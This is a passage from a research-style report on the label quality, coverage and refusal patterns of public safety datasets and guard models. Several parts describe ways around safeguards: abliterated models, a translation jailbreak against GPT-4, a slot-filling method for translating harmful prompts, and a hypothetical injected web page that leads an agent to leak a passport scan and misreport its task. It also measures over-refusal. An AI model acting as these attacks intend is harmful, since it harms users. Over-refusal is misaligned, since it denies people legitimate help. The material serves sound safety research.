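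Developers can also use the labels to filter pairs. The cost-model data for PKU-SafeRLHF labels both answers in each pair, so a developer can select only the pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. Ji and colleagues also publish the labelled question-answer pairs as a separate set on Hugging Face. HH-RLHF has no safety labels, so filtering it requires a judge, which Kumar and colleagues used.

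Filtering still makes sense for their purpose. They started from "abliterated" models, open models altered to stop them refusing, and wanted DPO to teach refusal again. A pair of harmful answers contains no refusal to learn from. Given the makers' design, the labels aren't inverted, but the unfiltered pairs are still unsuitable for this task.

### What models learn from filtered pairs

Kumar and colleagues trained their models with standard DPO on the PiKacHHU pairs and on a second set of 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails. They built the second set by using BeaverTails' own labels to pair safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, with up to 50 pairs per prompt. They then measured how often the models gave harmful answers on three public test sets.

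| | Llama 3, 8B | Qwen3, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers before DPO | 92.2% | 88.7% |
| After DPO on PiKacHHU (10,931 pairs before splitting) | 22.2% | 38.1% |
| After DPO on the BeaverTails pairs (45,175 before splitting) | 72.2% | 58.5% |
| Preferred the chosen answer on held-out PiKacHHU pairs | 88.9% | 86.1% |
| Preferred the chosen answer on held-out BeaverTails pairs | 63.2% | 61.0% |

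The BeaverTails set is four times as large, but the models learned much less from it. Kumar and colleagues suggest its pairs remain noisier even after filtering. Random noise in the safety labels is probably too small to explain the result. Under the same assumptions as for the harmlessness rankings, 81.68% agreement means each annotator is right about 90% of the time, and a majority of three about 97%. The models should then rank far more than 63% of the held-out pairs correctly. Errors that annotators share could explain the difference, as could the garbled text in some BeaverTails answers, which may make safe and unsafe answers hard to tell apart.

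The comparison also favours PiKacHHU. GPT-4o-mini selected the PiKacHHU pairs and then judged the trained models' answers, so models trained on those pairs learned the standard used to test them. The BeaverTails pairs follow the Peking University group's standard, and GPT-4o-mini may judge some answers unsafe that the group's annotators accepted. The BeaverTails figures also come from a single run per model, whereas the PiKacHHU figures are averages over three runs.

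After training on PiKacHHU, the models refused 0.0% to 1.6% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 16% to 34% in the audit. Clean pairs may be part of the reason, but the models are also larger and had learned to follow instructions before DPO, and Kumar and colleagues describe no SFT on the chosen answers. They report no run of the same models on the unfiltered pairs, which would be needed to measure the filter's effect.

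## Disputed safety labels and the guard models trained on them

Guard models are trained on safety labels instead of preference pairs, so a wrong label trains the guard on a wrong answer. Some disputed labels are simple mistakes. Others come from a model whose judgement differs from people's, or are right under one dataset's definition of "unsafe" and wrong under another's.

### How labels become a decision boundary

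A guard model reads a text and returns a probability $g$ that it is unsafe. Developers usually train it with the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log g$ for an item labelled unsafe and $-\log(1-g)$ for an item labelled safe. Take a group of items so similar that the guard cannot tell them apart, and let $s$ be the share that annotators labelled unsafe. The average loss on the group is

$$-s\log g-(1-s)\log(1-g),$$

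which is lowest at $g=s$. The guard therefore learns to return the share of unsafe labels among similar items. With the usual threshold of 0.5, it flags a text if most similar training items had the unsafe label. The decision boundary runs where those labels split evenly.

Label errors can move this boundary. Let $a$ be the share of unsafe items that annotators mark safe, $b$ the share of safe items that they mark unsafe, and $q$ the true share of unsafe items in the group. The share of unsafe labels is then $s = q(1-a)+(1-q)b$, and it reaches one half at

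$$q^* = \frac{\tfrac12-b}{1-a-b}.$$

| Unsafe items marked safe ($a$) | Safe items marked unsafe ($b$) | True unsafe share at which the guard starts to flag ($q^*$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 0% | 71% |
| 0% | 30% | 29% |
| 60% | 0% | Never |

Labeling errors that are equally common in both directions make the guard less confident but don't move its decision boundary. One-sided errors make the guard too lenient or too strict. In the last row, annotators miss most harmful items of a certain kind, and the guard learns to pass all items of that kind.

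### Finding errors by comparing similar items

Checking labels by hand is expensive. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, paid 1.5 cents per judgement for its Civil Comments dataset of about two million online comments. Ten judgements on each of its seven labels came to roughly two million dollars. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, therefore built a tool called Docta that looks for errors without knowing the true labels. It works in five steps:

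1. A language model turns each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. For each text, the program finds the two nearest neighbours and assumes that all three have the same true label.
3. It counts how often the three recorded labels agree, then solves for the error rates that best explain the counts.
4. It ranks the items by how well their labels match those of their neighbours. The estimated error rates determine how many of the worst matches it flags.
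5. It changes the flagged labels.

A simplified case shows why agreement among neighbours reveals the error rate. If annotators mislabel safe and unsafe items equally often, at rate $e$, three neighbours with the same true label have matching recorded labels with probability

$$(1-e)^3+e^3 = 1-3e(1-e).$$

If 70% of the triples match, $e$ is about 11%.

Zhu and colleagues applied the tool to 11 datasets and found an unweighted average of 6.16% label errors, though they caution that people have not fully verified these errors. Seven of the datasets use Civil Comments, each with a different label such as insult or threat, and average 4.1%. The other four contain conversations and average 9.7%.

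| Dataset | Estimated error rates for the two classes, safe and unsafe (lower rate first) | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 11.1% and 15.4% | 6.96% |
| Safe-RLHF | 10.7% and 12.5% | 4.46% |
| Anthropic red-team data | 17.4% and 18.7% | 12.36% |
| Anthropic harmless data | 49.8% and 50.2% | 15.11% |

The highest figure is mostly a result of how the data was prepared, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. HH-RLHF has no safety labels, so they split each harmlessness pair and labelled the preferred conversation harmless and the other harmful. When both conversations were harmful, one was wrongly labelled harmless. With estimated error rates of about 50%, the labels were no better than random. When they kept the pairs together and looked for wrong preferences instead, the tool flagged 5.4%.

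Something similar probably happened with Anthropic's red-team data. Each conversation has one harmfulness score on a five-level scale. Zhu and colleagues split the conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation. One of the errors they list is an exchange labeled "harmful" in which a user asks for help with a plan and the model asks what kind of help. The label was presumably due to what came later in the conversation.

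The figures for BeaverTails and Safe-RLHF are more informative, because both datasets came with safety labels on single answers. The Safe-RLHF data dates from 2023, so its 4.46% figure may not hold for the 2024 PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Agreement among the BeaverTails annotators provides a rough independent check on that dataset's figure. They agreed 81.68% of the time, which implies that each was wrong about 10% of the time, close to the tool's estimate of 11% to 15%.

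The two estimates may be less independent than they look. Zhu and colleagues describe BeaverTails as having more than 300,000 conversations, which matches the number of annotations in the larger release, where each question-answer pair appears about three times. If the repeats stayed in the data, an item's nearest neighbours were often the same text with another annotator's label. The tool would then have been counting annotator disagreements, and many of its corrections would amount to a majority vote.

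The assumption that neighbours share a label can also fail. BeaverTails has about six different answers per question, and a refusal shares much of its text with a harmful answer to the same question. The two answers' vectors may be close even though one answer is safe and the other unsafe, and the tool could then flag a correct label.

The estimates for Civil Comments are harder to believe. Its harmless comments outnumber harmful ones by about ten to one, but the estimated error rates for toxicity are possible only if each label covers at least 23% of the comments. Either the researchers estimated the error rates on a more balanced sample, or the estimates are far off.

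A more basic limit is that the method detects only inconsistent labels. If annotators apply a mistaken rule to every item of some kind, neighbouring items have matching labels and the tool doesn't flag them. For example, labels that consistently follow the BeaverTails rule on demonstrations would pass the check even if a developer thinks the rule is wrong. The 6.96% for BeaverTails therefore doesn't cover disputes over the guide itself.

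### What correcting the labels changed

Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, as classifiers on the original and the corrected labels. They tested each classifier in two ways. The "own" test used the same kind of labels, original or corrected, that the classifier was trained on. The "shared" test used only the items whose labels the tool had left unchanged. The table shows accuracy in percent, with original labels first and corrected labels second.

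| Dataset | Classifier | Own test | Shared test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | BERT | 88.44 → 92.14 | 91.64 → 92.05 |
| | GPT-2 | 86.15 → 91.46 | 90.30 → 91.31 |
| Safe-RLHF | BERT | 86.04 → 91.38 | 90.22 → 91.28 |
| | GPT-2 | 88.44 → 92.44 | 91.61 → 92.40 |
| Anthropic red-team data | BERT | 79.26 → 82.13 | 82.12 → 82.88 |
| | GPT-2 | 81.53 → 83.15 | 84.31 → 84.42 |

The gains of 1.6 to 5.3 points on each classifier's own test set are weak evidence that correction produced better classifiers, because correction makes each label agree better with its neighbours and so makes the corrected test easier to predict. On the shared test, which had the same items for both classifiers, correction added only 0.1 to 1.1 points.

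The boundary formula predicts small gains. The tool estimated similar error rates for safe and unsafe items in all three datasets, which would move the boundary less than three points from 50%. The classifiers could average out most of these errors on their own. But the shared test leaves out every item whose label the tool disputed, so it can't show whether the classifiers improved on the difficult cases.

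People checked the corrections only for toxicity in Civil Comments, not for BeaverTails or Safe-RLHF. Zhu and colleagues took 1,000 comments that the tool had flagged and 1,000 that it had not, and had their own workers relabel those where the original and corrected labels disagreed. On this sample, F1 rose from 47.33 to 53.89 for BERT and from 41.27 to 55.16 for GPT-2. These large gains suggest that many of the corrections were right. But half of the sample was flagged comments, so a test with the normal mix would show smaller gains.

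### GPT-4 as the annotator

Most of the labels in WildGuardTrain came from GPT-4. Rao and colleagues audited these labels and found them weakest on response harm, where they matched the human vote on 82% of items.

Suppose a guard copies GPT-4's response-harm labels perfectly. On a test that GPT-4 labelled, it scores 100%. On a test that people labelled, it scores about 82%. A developer who holds out part of WildGuardTrain to measure progress would see only the first score. The guard's own mistakes come on top. If it matches GPT-4 on 90% of answers and its departures have nothing to do with GPT-4's mistakes, it agrees with people on

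$$0.9\times0.82+0.1\times0.18 \approx 76\%$$

of them. At the audited rate, people would dispute about 6,400 response labels among the 35,642 synthetic items with answers.

A real guard does not have to inherit all of these errors. It learns how often each label appears among similar items, so GPT-4's occasional mistakes can average out, and only those it repeats on similar items pass to the guard. On XSTest-Resp, a test of model answers that the same team built, WildGuard scored an F1 of 94.7 for response harm, against 91.3 for its teacher, GPT-4. For refusal, WildGuard scored 92.8 against GPT-4's 98.1.

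The human labels in WildGuardTest partly protect against circular testing, because a guard that copied GPT-4 perfectly would still be marked wrong wherever GPT-4 disagreed with those labels. But the researchers rechecked only the items on which GPT-4 disagreed with the human vote, so any label they changed moved towards GPT-4's answer. If they had changed a third of the disputed response labels, GPT-4's agreement with the test would have risen from 82% to 88%.

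The annotators also disagreed with one another, and their kappas help in judging how good GPT-4's 82% is. If half of the answers are refusals, the kappa of 0.72 for refusal means that two annotators agree on 86% of answers. Assuming again that annotators are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, each is right about 92% of the time, and a majority of three about 98%. A fourth annotator would then match the majority vote on about 91% of answers, which is less than GPT-4's 95%.

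| Task | GPT-4 matches the human vote | Kappa among three annotators | Estimated match for a fourth annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt harm | 92% | 0.55 | 84% |
| Response harm | 82% | 0.50 | 85% |
| Refusal | 95% | 0.72 | 91% |

The estimates assume that 44% of prompts are harmful, the share calculated earlier for the WildGuardMix test, and that 30% of answers are. The 30% comes from the training data, where 59% of the prompts with answers are harmful and half of the answers to those prompts comply. The audited items are not the test items, and with 500 of them, chance could move the 82% by about three points either way. GPT-4 was therefore about as close to the human vote on response harm as another person would have been, and closer than that on the other two tasks.

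Much of the 18% disagreement thus reflects how hard it is to say whether an answer is harmful. When many annotators share the work, their individual biases partly cancel out. GPT-4 labeled nearly everything with the same biases, so its errors are more likely to shift the boundary between harmful and harmless. The agreement rate doesn't show the direction of any shift. Guards trained on the data would be too strict if GPT-4 mostly called harmless answers harmful, and too lenient in the opposite case.

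A small part of WildGuardTrain has weaker labels. Rao and colleagues labeled 1,888 prompts from real chat logs with OpenAI's Moderation API and considered an audit unnecessary. The API detects toxicity, which covers only some kinds of harm. It scored 46.6 for response harm on XSTest-Resp, about half of GPT-4's score, although judging responses is a different task from judging prompts.

### Questions judged alone or with their answers

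The Peking University group labelled question and answer together, while WildGuardMix has separate labels for each, so annotators who agree completely about a conversation can still label it differently.

| Conversation | BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful question, refusal | Safe | Prompt harmful, response harmless, refusal |
| Harmful question, helpful answer | Unsafe | Prompt harmful, response harmful, compliance |
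| Harmless question, needless refusal | Safe | Prompt harmless, response harmless, refusal |
| Harmful question, no answer | Does not occur | Prompt harmful |

Annotators can confuse the two kinds of label within one dataset. Zhu and colleagues list a BeaverTails item in which a user asks how to hack Amazon to get free books, and the model replies that this cannot be done legally. An annotator marked it unsafe, and the tool changed the label to safe, which is correct under the group's own rule. The annotator may have made a mistake or may have judged only the question.

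### Rechecking labels under one policy

If the definitions differ, a natural remedy is to judge every item by the same written rules. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system of language models that imitates a trial. The system retrieves three relevant passages from OpenAI's usage policies and the safety standard of MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. One model argues that an answer breaks the rules, and another defends it. After two rounds, a judge model scores the answer from 1 to 3 on both policy violations and practical danger. A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 borderline, and 5 or 6 unsafe.

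Suleymanov and colleagues compared these verdicts with the labels in public test sets and found multiple cases in which, by their account, human labellers had missed a violation. They report these mainly in JailJudge and HarmBench, two collections of jailbreak attempts. Their two leading examples come from JailJudge, so they are not evidence of errors in the four datasets. In one, a model explains how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. In the other, a model playing a character agrees to write a fake news article that will cause panic. JailJudge labels both answers safe, but Suleymanov and colleagues call them unsafe under the MLCommons standard.

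The diabetes answer is dangerous under almost any rule. The fake news answer is harder to judge, because the quoted part offers to help but contains no article. The offer alone is a violation under the MLCommons rule, which covers encouraging or endorsing a crime. A labeller who looked for harmful content could reasonably have found none. The original label was an error only if the labeller should have followed the MLCommons rule.

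The same would happen with BeaverTails, whose guide treats an invented account of a foreign election as safe. Suleymanov and colleagues cite a policy clause against presenting misleading information as fact, and under it the account would probably be unsafe, even though the BeaverTails annotator had followed instructions.

CourtGuard's results show how much the choice of policy matters. With Llama 3 as the underlying model and access to only the MLCommons standard, the system scored an F1 of 72.9 on 445 items sampled from WildGuardMix. When it also had access to OpenAI's policies, its F1 rose to 80.0 and its accuracy rose by three points, or about 13 items. The models' answers vary from run to run, so chance may explain some of the change, but the test items and their labels were the same both times.

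The system also has one definition of safety built in, since it automatically marks as safe any answer that contains an explicit refusal phrase, whatever the question was. This matches the BeaverTails rule but makes the system unsuitable for checking labels on prompts alone.

Suleymanov and colleagues also tested other guards on samples from BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows recall, the share of items labelled unsafe that each guard flagged.

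| Guard | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 48% | 78% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (OpenAI) | 54% | 85% |
| WildGuard | 81% | 97% |
| CourtGuard, built on GPT-OSS | 74% | 98% |

All four guard models missed many more of the unsafe items in BeaverTails, though the same research group wrote the guidelines for both datasets. Label errors explain part of the gap. The error rates that Zhu and colleagues estimated imply that 8% to 13% of the unsafe labels in BeaverTails are wrong, so a perfect guard would reach a recall of only 87% to 92%. WildGuard's recall is not far below that range, but Llama Guard 4's is much lower. Stricter rules in the BeaverTails guide or garbled text in some of its answers could account for the rest. The sample has only 150 items, and the published scores imply that more than 90% of them are labeled unsafe.

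A shared policy seems to help people agree. Three annotators judged 850 answers to nine kinds of attack under the MLCommons policy, with an average kappa of 0.786. This average is somewhat inflated because two of the nine sets are listed with a kappa of exactly 1, although the guards' scores show that one contains only safe answers and the other only unsafe ones. Kappa is undefined in that case, since its numerator and denominator are both zero. Without these two sets the average is 0.72, still well above the 0.50 for response harm in WildGuardTest. The comparison is loose because the answers differ, and many of the attacks produce either a plain refusal or plain compliance. For Puzzler, an attack that hints at the harmful request without stating it, kappa was only 0.475.

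### Pooling the datasets without converting the labels

Suppose a developer combines BeaverTails with WildGuardMix to train a guard that checks users' questions before a chat model sees them. To make the formats match, the developer keeps the questions and a safe-or-unsafe label for each, and drops the answers.

BeaverTails might have six answers to the question about hacking Amazon, with five refusals correctly labelled safe and one working method correctly labelled unsafe. Without the answers, the question itself is labelled safe five times and unsafe once. WildGuardMix adds it once more, correctly labelled as a harmful prompt. Two of the seven labels are then unsafe, so the guard learns a probability of about 29% that the question is unsafe and lets it through.

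The damage is worst for questions that the answering model usually refused. Alpaca-7B answered more than half of its prompts unsafely, so most harmful questions would still have mostly unsafe labels. The questions it usually refused were probably among the most blatantly harmful, and the guard would learn to pass them as safe.

A guard that classifies answers can err in the opposite direction. If the developer keeps the answers but applies WildGuardMix's prompt-harm label to the whole conversation, 10,551 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuardTrain become "unsafe", while BeaverTails labels such refusals safe. Using the response-harm label would avoid this conflict, but the developer has to notice that the dataset labels prompt harm and response harm in separate columns. Otherwise the guard may learn to block refusals, and a team using it to score chat models would then count proper refusals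 as harmful answers.

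## Languages, harms and situations the datasets leave out

Checking labels can improve the items in a dataset, but it can't add kinds of requests that nobody collected. The dataset's own test set usually lacks those requests too.

Rao and colleagues retrained WildGuard without its 1,888 prompts from real chat logs. On WildGuardTest, F1 for prompt harm went from 88.9 to 88.7, and F1 for response harm rose by about a point. On ToxicChat, whose prompts come from real conversations, F1 fell by 10.3 points, a loss that testing on WildGuardTest alone would have missed.

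### Languages

All four datasets are almost entirely in English. Ji and colleagues required their BeaverTails annotators to be proficient in English, and Rao and colleagues recruited English speakers to label WildGuardTest. Some WildGuardTrain prompts ask for an answer in another language, such as a stereotyped paragraph in French, but the request itself is in English.

Developers who need safety data in other languages usually translate an English dataset. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used two open translation models to expand WildGuardTrain into 1.47 million items across 17 languages, including the original English. Each language has the same 86,759 items, so translation added no requests that the English dataset lacked. The full training set, PolyGuardMix, also includes about 430,000 real chats in many languages.

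*PolyGuard* checked its translations on 50 items in each of 16 languages, with three annotators per item. The average quality score was 81 out of 100. The annotators agreed only moderately on whether an item was harmful, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa) of 0.46. Agreement between the majority labels for the English text and its translation was much higher, at 0.94. The translations kept the meaning of the English, including in disputed cases, but the same annotators judged both versions of each item, which probably raised the 0.94. *PolyGuard* copies the safety labels from English to the other languages, so a request has the same label everywhere, even if it is harmless in one country and dangerous in another. *PL-Guard* (2025), which introduces a Polish safety benchmark, raises a related objection that machine-translated data may miss nuances of the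 target language.

Translated data is also used to train other models. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) introduces an open guard model whose multilingual version was trained on 1.64 million answers, 64% of them from PolyGuardMix. Although 96.6% of the PolyGuardMix answers have unique text, about 60% of them are, by the published counts, WildGuardTrain's 37,976 answers repeated in 17 languages.

English training data transfers unevenly to other languages. Kumar, Jain and colleagues tested several guards on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts. Aegis-Guard, which NVIDIA trained on HH-RLHF prompts, had an F1 of 90.9 in English and 79.5 in the other languages. MD-Judge, a guard of similar size, scored 91.2 and 38.5, and PolyGuard's largest model scored 95.7 and 83.1.

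Chat models show the same unevenness. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026), which presents a safety test in Albanian, recalls a 2023 experiment in which researchers translated harmful prompts into less widely used languages with Google Translate and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested newer open models on prompts from two sources. They took 2,500 harmful prompts from WildGuardTrain into 44 languages, and 200 from HarmBench, a collection made for testing, into 60. A model with good safeguards often refuses to translate a harmful prompt, so they worked in steps:

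1. A language model finds the words that make the prompt harmful and replaces them with labelled slots. "Write a leaflet praising [an extremist group]" is an example of such a template.
2. The model translates the template, which no longer contains anything harmful.
3. It fills the slots in the target language with generic harmful terms, with harmless ones such as a gardening club, or with real groups and events from the local culture.
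4. Other models check the results for meaning, fluency and harm.

The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each model answered unsafely. "Original" prompts are the unchanged English versions, "translated" prompts use generic terms, and "localised" prompts use local terms.

| Model | WildGuardMix prompts: original | Translated | Localised | HarmBench prompts: original | Translated | Localised |
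|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2.8 | 10.7 | 10.8 | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 3.2 | 14.2 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 |
| Apertus 8B | 4.3 | 10.5 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 |

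On the WildGuardMix prompts, translation made Gemma, Olmo and both Apertus models fail 2.4 to 4.4 times as often. Llama failed less often after translation on both WildGuardMix and HarmBench, and Qwen and GPT-OSS almost never failed. But GPT-OSS also refused 45% of the harmless versions of the WildGuardMix prompts. The English figures for HarmBench come from only 200 prompts, so Llama's 13% failure rate could be about five points off by chance.

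WildGuardMix has been public since 2024, and some of these models may have been trained on its English prompts or similar ones. If so, the low English scores partly reflect familiarity with such prompts, and an English-only test would overstate the models' safety.

Most models failed less often with local terms than with generic ones, but often on different prompts. Of the requests that broke a model in either version, only 40% to 45% broke it in both. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that local terms reveal failures that translation misses. Any second term, local or not, would probably reveal some of these failures, because they also found that the same template often breaks a model with some terms and not with others.

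The localised prompts keep the labels of the English originals, so a prompt that names a violent local movement may be more serious than its label suggests. Fluent speakers who checked a sample agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones, so GPT-OSS's 45% is probably too high. Filling slots also cannot introduce a kind of harm that the English prompts lack. *AlbanianLLMSafety* notes that Chinese safety benchmarks cover politically sensitive subjects and local forms of misinformation that English benchmarks leave out.

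### Harm categories

The category lists of BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix overlap on hate, violence, privacy, sexual content and fraud, but differ on many other harms. "No" in the table means the list has no category of that name, although a few such items may fall under a broader category.

| Harm | BeaverTails (14 categories) | PKU-SafeRLHF (19) | WildGuardMix (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
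| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright | No | Yes | Yes |
| False information | Only on ethics, law and safety | No | Two categories |
| Child abuse | Yes | No | No |
| Animal abuse | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-harm and mental health | Self-harm | Psychological harm | Mental health crises and over-reliance |
| Human trafficking | No | Yes | No |
| Public health, environmental damage | No | Yes | No |
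| Harmful actions by an AI agent | No | No | No |

A missing category matters more when a model writes the prompts. Anthropic's red-teamers could ask about anything that occurred to them. For PKU-SafeRLHF and the direct prompts in WildGuardMix, the researchers had a model write prompts category by category, so it was unlikely to write about a harm outside the list. Only 553 of WildGuardTrain's 22,575 direct harmful items fall under "other harms". About a third of the disguised harmful items do, but that label doesn't identify the harm.

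Other harms have their own categories but relatively few examples. WildGuardTrain has 6,343 items on social stereotypes and discrimination but 1,599 on cyberattacks and 1,482 on misinformation that causes material harm. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that BeaverTails has too few items on child abuse and animal abuse compared with violence. Rare categories are also hard to test. WildGuardTest has 48 harmful prompts about cyberattacks, so a guard model that misses 13% of such prompts on average could easily miss anywhere from 3% to 23% of those 48.

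Real users also ask about different harms than the datasets emphasise. Kumar, Jain and colleagues had GPT-4o categorise the harmful material in PolyGuardMix. Non-violent crime and hate were the most common categories in the part translated from WildGuardMix, while sex crimes and sexual content were the most common in the real chats. Sexual content makes up only about 5% of the harmful items in WildGuardTrain.

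None of the three lists has a category for harm done by an agent, a model that can use tools such as a browser or a payment service. The PKU-SafeRLHF paper mentions agents as a growing concern, but its 19 categories describe questions and answers. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train ticket. The agent reads a web page containing a hidden instruction to send the user's passport scan to a stranger, sends it, and then reports that it has booked the ticket. An annotator using WildGuardMix's three questions would correctly mark the prompt and the response as harmless and the exchange as compliance, because the format does not record the action that caused the harm.

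### Long conversations and disguised requests

Among the four datasets, only HH-RLHF has conversations of several turns. The other three consist of single exchanges. In BeaverTails, the questions average 13.61 words and the answers average 61.

Some requests become harmful only over several turns. A user might ask for a polite letter from a bank to an elderly customer, then for a more urgent tone, and then for a space where the customer can fill in a password. A dataset that kept only the first request would contain a harmless letter, correctly labelled safe. A guard model trained on single exchanges has not been trained to judge the three requests together.

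Ji and colleagues saw the conversations in HH-RLHF as a drawback because many of the turns have little to do with helpfulness or harmlessness. They trained Alpaca-7B on HH-RLHF with ordinary RLHF, and the resulting model beat the original in 65% of comparisons on helpfulness and 66% on harmlessness. With Safe RLHF on BeaverTails, the figures were 86% and 83%. Most of that difference probably comes from the method, because ordinary RLHF on single preferences from their own annotators gave 65% and 69%, about the same as with HH-RLHF. The comparison therefore doesn't show that long conversations make poor training data.

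Datasets of direct questions also leave out the disguised prompts that people often use to seek harmful answers. The table gives F1 scores for classifying response harm for BeaverDam, which was trained only on BeaverTails, and WildGuard, whose training data includes disguised prompts.

| Test | BeaverDam | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 89.9 | 84.4 |
| SafeRLHF | 72.1 | 64.2 |
| WildGuardTest, direct prompts | 74.3 | 81.5 |
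| WildGuardTest, disguised prompts | 51.2 | 68.4 |
| HarmBench answers | 58.4 | 86.3 |

BeaverDam scores higher than WildGuard on both of the Peking University group's tests, which share BeaverDam's definitions. On WildGuardTest it trails by 7 points on direct prompts and by 17 on disguised ones. The gap is widest on HarmBench, at 28 points, and 569 of the 602 HarmBench items have a disguised prompt. BeaverDam also started from an older model, Llama-7B, while WildGuard started from a newer Mistral model. That could explain part of a constant gap, but it explains less well why the gap widens on disguised prompts. Rao and colleagues also tried several starting models for WildGuard and found only small differences.

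### Older models as the source of answers

The models that wrote the answers all date from 2024 or earlier. They include the Alpaca models behind BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF and the eight models that Rao and colleagues used for WildGuardMix: GPT-3.5, OLMo-7B, Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and three Dolphin models (versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral). GPT-4 wrote some of the more complicated answers. Ji and colleagues used Alpaca models because they are small and because their fine-tuning data is public, so researchers can trace how further training changes them.

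This becomes a disadvantage when a developer trains a much stronger model. SFT on the old answers teaches the model to write like a weaker one. In preference training, a pair of clumsy answers shows which kind of clumsiness annotators disliked, but it gives little guidance on choosing between two fluent, accurate answers when one reveals slightly too much. Much of the effect of DPO on such pairs is also to make a strong model less likely to write sentences it would never have written.

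A developer can keep a dataset's prompts and replace its answers. Neuwinger and colleagues had Gemma 4 write new answers for SFT, then ran DPO on pairs they sampled from the model they were training. For Apertus 8B, SFT cut unsafe answers on the WildGuardMix prompts from 10.5% to 2.3%, and DPO then cut them to 0.5%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 12.5% to 14.2% after SFT and fell to 8.0% after DPO. The team did not train the same model on the original WildGuardMix answers, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from newer answers.

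The jailbreak tactics in a guard model's training data go out of date, as the responses do. Rao and colleagues took their tactics from two collections of chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, which cannot include tactics that users discovered after the logs were collected.

### Templated refusals

Refusals in public safety data tend to repeat a few stock phrases even when the prompts vary. Liu and colleagues measured this in WildGuardMix, the only one of this report's four datasets in their study, and in two related collections. Besides the two-token sequences described earlier, they looked at longer sequences, how evenly the answers use the vocabulary (token entropy), and how many different words occur within a short stretch of text. The second row converts entropy, assuming they measured it in bits, into the number of equally common tokens that would give the same value.

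| Measure, answers only | WildGuardMix | Tülu 3 mixture | WildJailbreak | Ordinary instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 11.11 | 10.05 | 9.18 | 12.05 |
| Equivalent number of tokens | about 2,200 | about 1,100 | about 580 | about 4,200 |
| Distinct three-token sequences | 54.1% | 31.2% | 40.8% | 71.6% |
| Variety within short stretches | 0.637 | 0.659 | 0.672 | 0.753 |

WildGuardMix is the most varied of the three safety collections on the first and third measures but the most repetitive within short stretches. Including the prompts in the count can hide repetition in the answers. In the Tülu 3 mixture, the share of distinct two-token sequences is 10.3% for the answers alone and 21.8% with the prompts. SFT normally computes its loss only on the answers, so the model is trained to give nearly the same apology to thousands of different questions. It can lower the loss by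 learning to apologise whenever a question resembles those in the training data.

This is probably partly because Rao and colleagues used the same sentence every time to ask for a refusal. They also collected refusals of harmless prompts, because a guard model needs examples of over-refusal. By their counts, 7,270 of the 17,821 refusals in the main synthetic set (41%) answer a harmless prompt. A developer who reuses WildGuardMix for SFT needs to use the labels to remove these, or the model will learn to over-refuse.

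Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 examples from the Tülu 3 data, raising the share of safety examples from none to all. They report that false refusals on XSTest rose from 63% with no safety data to 74% when it made up 10% of the examples, 84% at 40%, and 97% at 100%. The 63% figure is odd, because a model fine-tuned without safety examples has little reason to refuse most harmless questions. They define the measure as the "precision" of rejecting benign prompts, so it may not be a plain refusal rate, and the upward trend is more informative than the levels. The experiment varied the amount of safety data but not the variety of its refusals, so it is unclear how much of the rise is due to repetition.

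One study traces false refusals to the model's internal activations, which vary more along a single direction as the share of safety data grows. Adding a penalty for this variation to the training loss cut false refusals by more than 35 percentage points, while the model still refused 98% of unsafe prompts.

### What newer datasets add

Newer datasets fill some of these gaps, and WildGuardMix supplied the disguised prompts that BeaverTails lacked. Neuwinger and colleagues list recent test sets for Indonesian, Southeast Asian and African settings. Training on their own data, built from the WildGuardMix prompts, reduced the share of unsafe answers to the separate HarmBench prompts from 10.3% to 1.4% for Apertus 8B and from 21.5% to 2.9% for Olmo 3 7B. Safety improved almost as much in languages absent from the training data as in those included, so a developer may not need separate data for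 every language.

The training raised Olmo's refusals of harmless HarmBench-style prompts from 2.7% to 19.8%. It also lowered the scores of the four chat models that the team trained by 7 to 16 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The refusal figure is probably too high, for the same reason as GPT-OSS's.

Evidence that real chats help is more mixed. Kumar, Jain and colleagues trained guards on the translated WildGuardMix data alone, on real chats alone and on both. On a set of outside tests, the guard based on Mistral's Ministral model caught 85.8% of unsafe items after training on real chats and 77.1% after training on translations. These tests contain only unsafe items, so a guard that flags more of everything scores higher. On multilingual tests that also penalise false alarms, the advantage shrank to 1.5 points. Real chats helped most on ToxicChat, as they had for WildGuard.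 Guards trained only on real chats scored about 20 points lower on the translated WildGuardTest, but that test has the same categories and single-exchange format as the translated training data.

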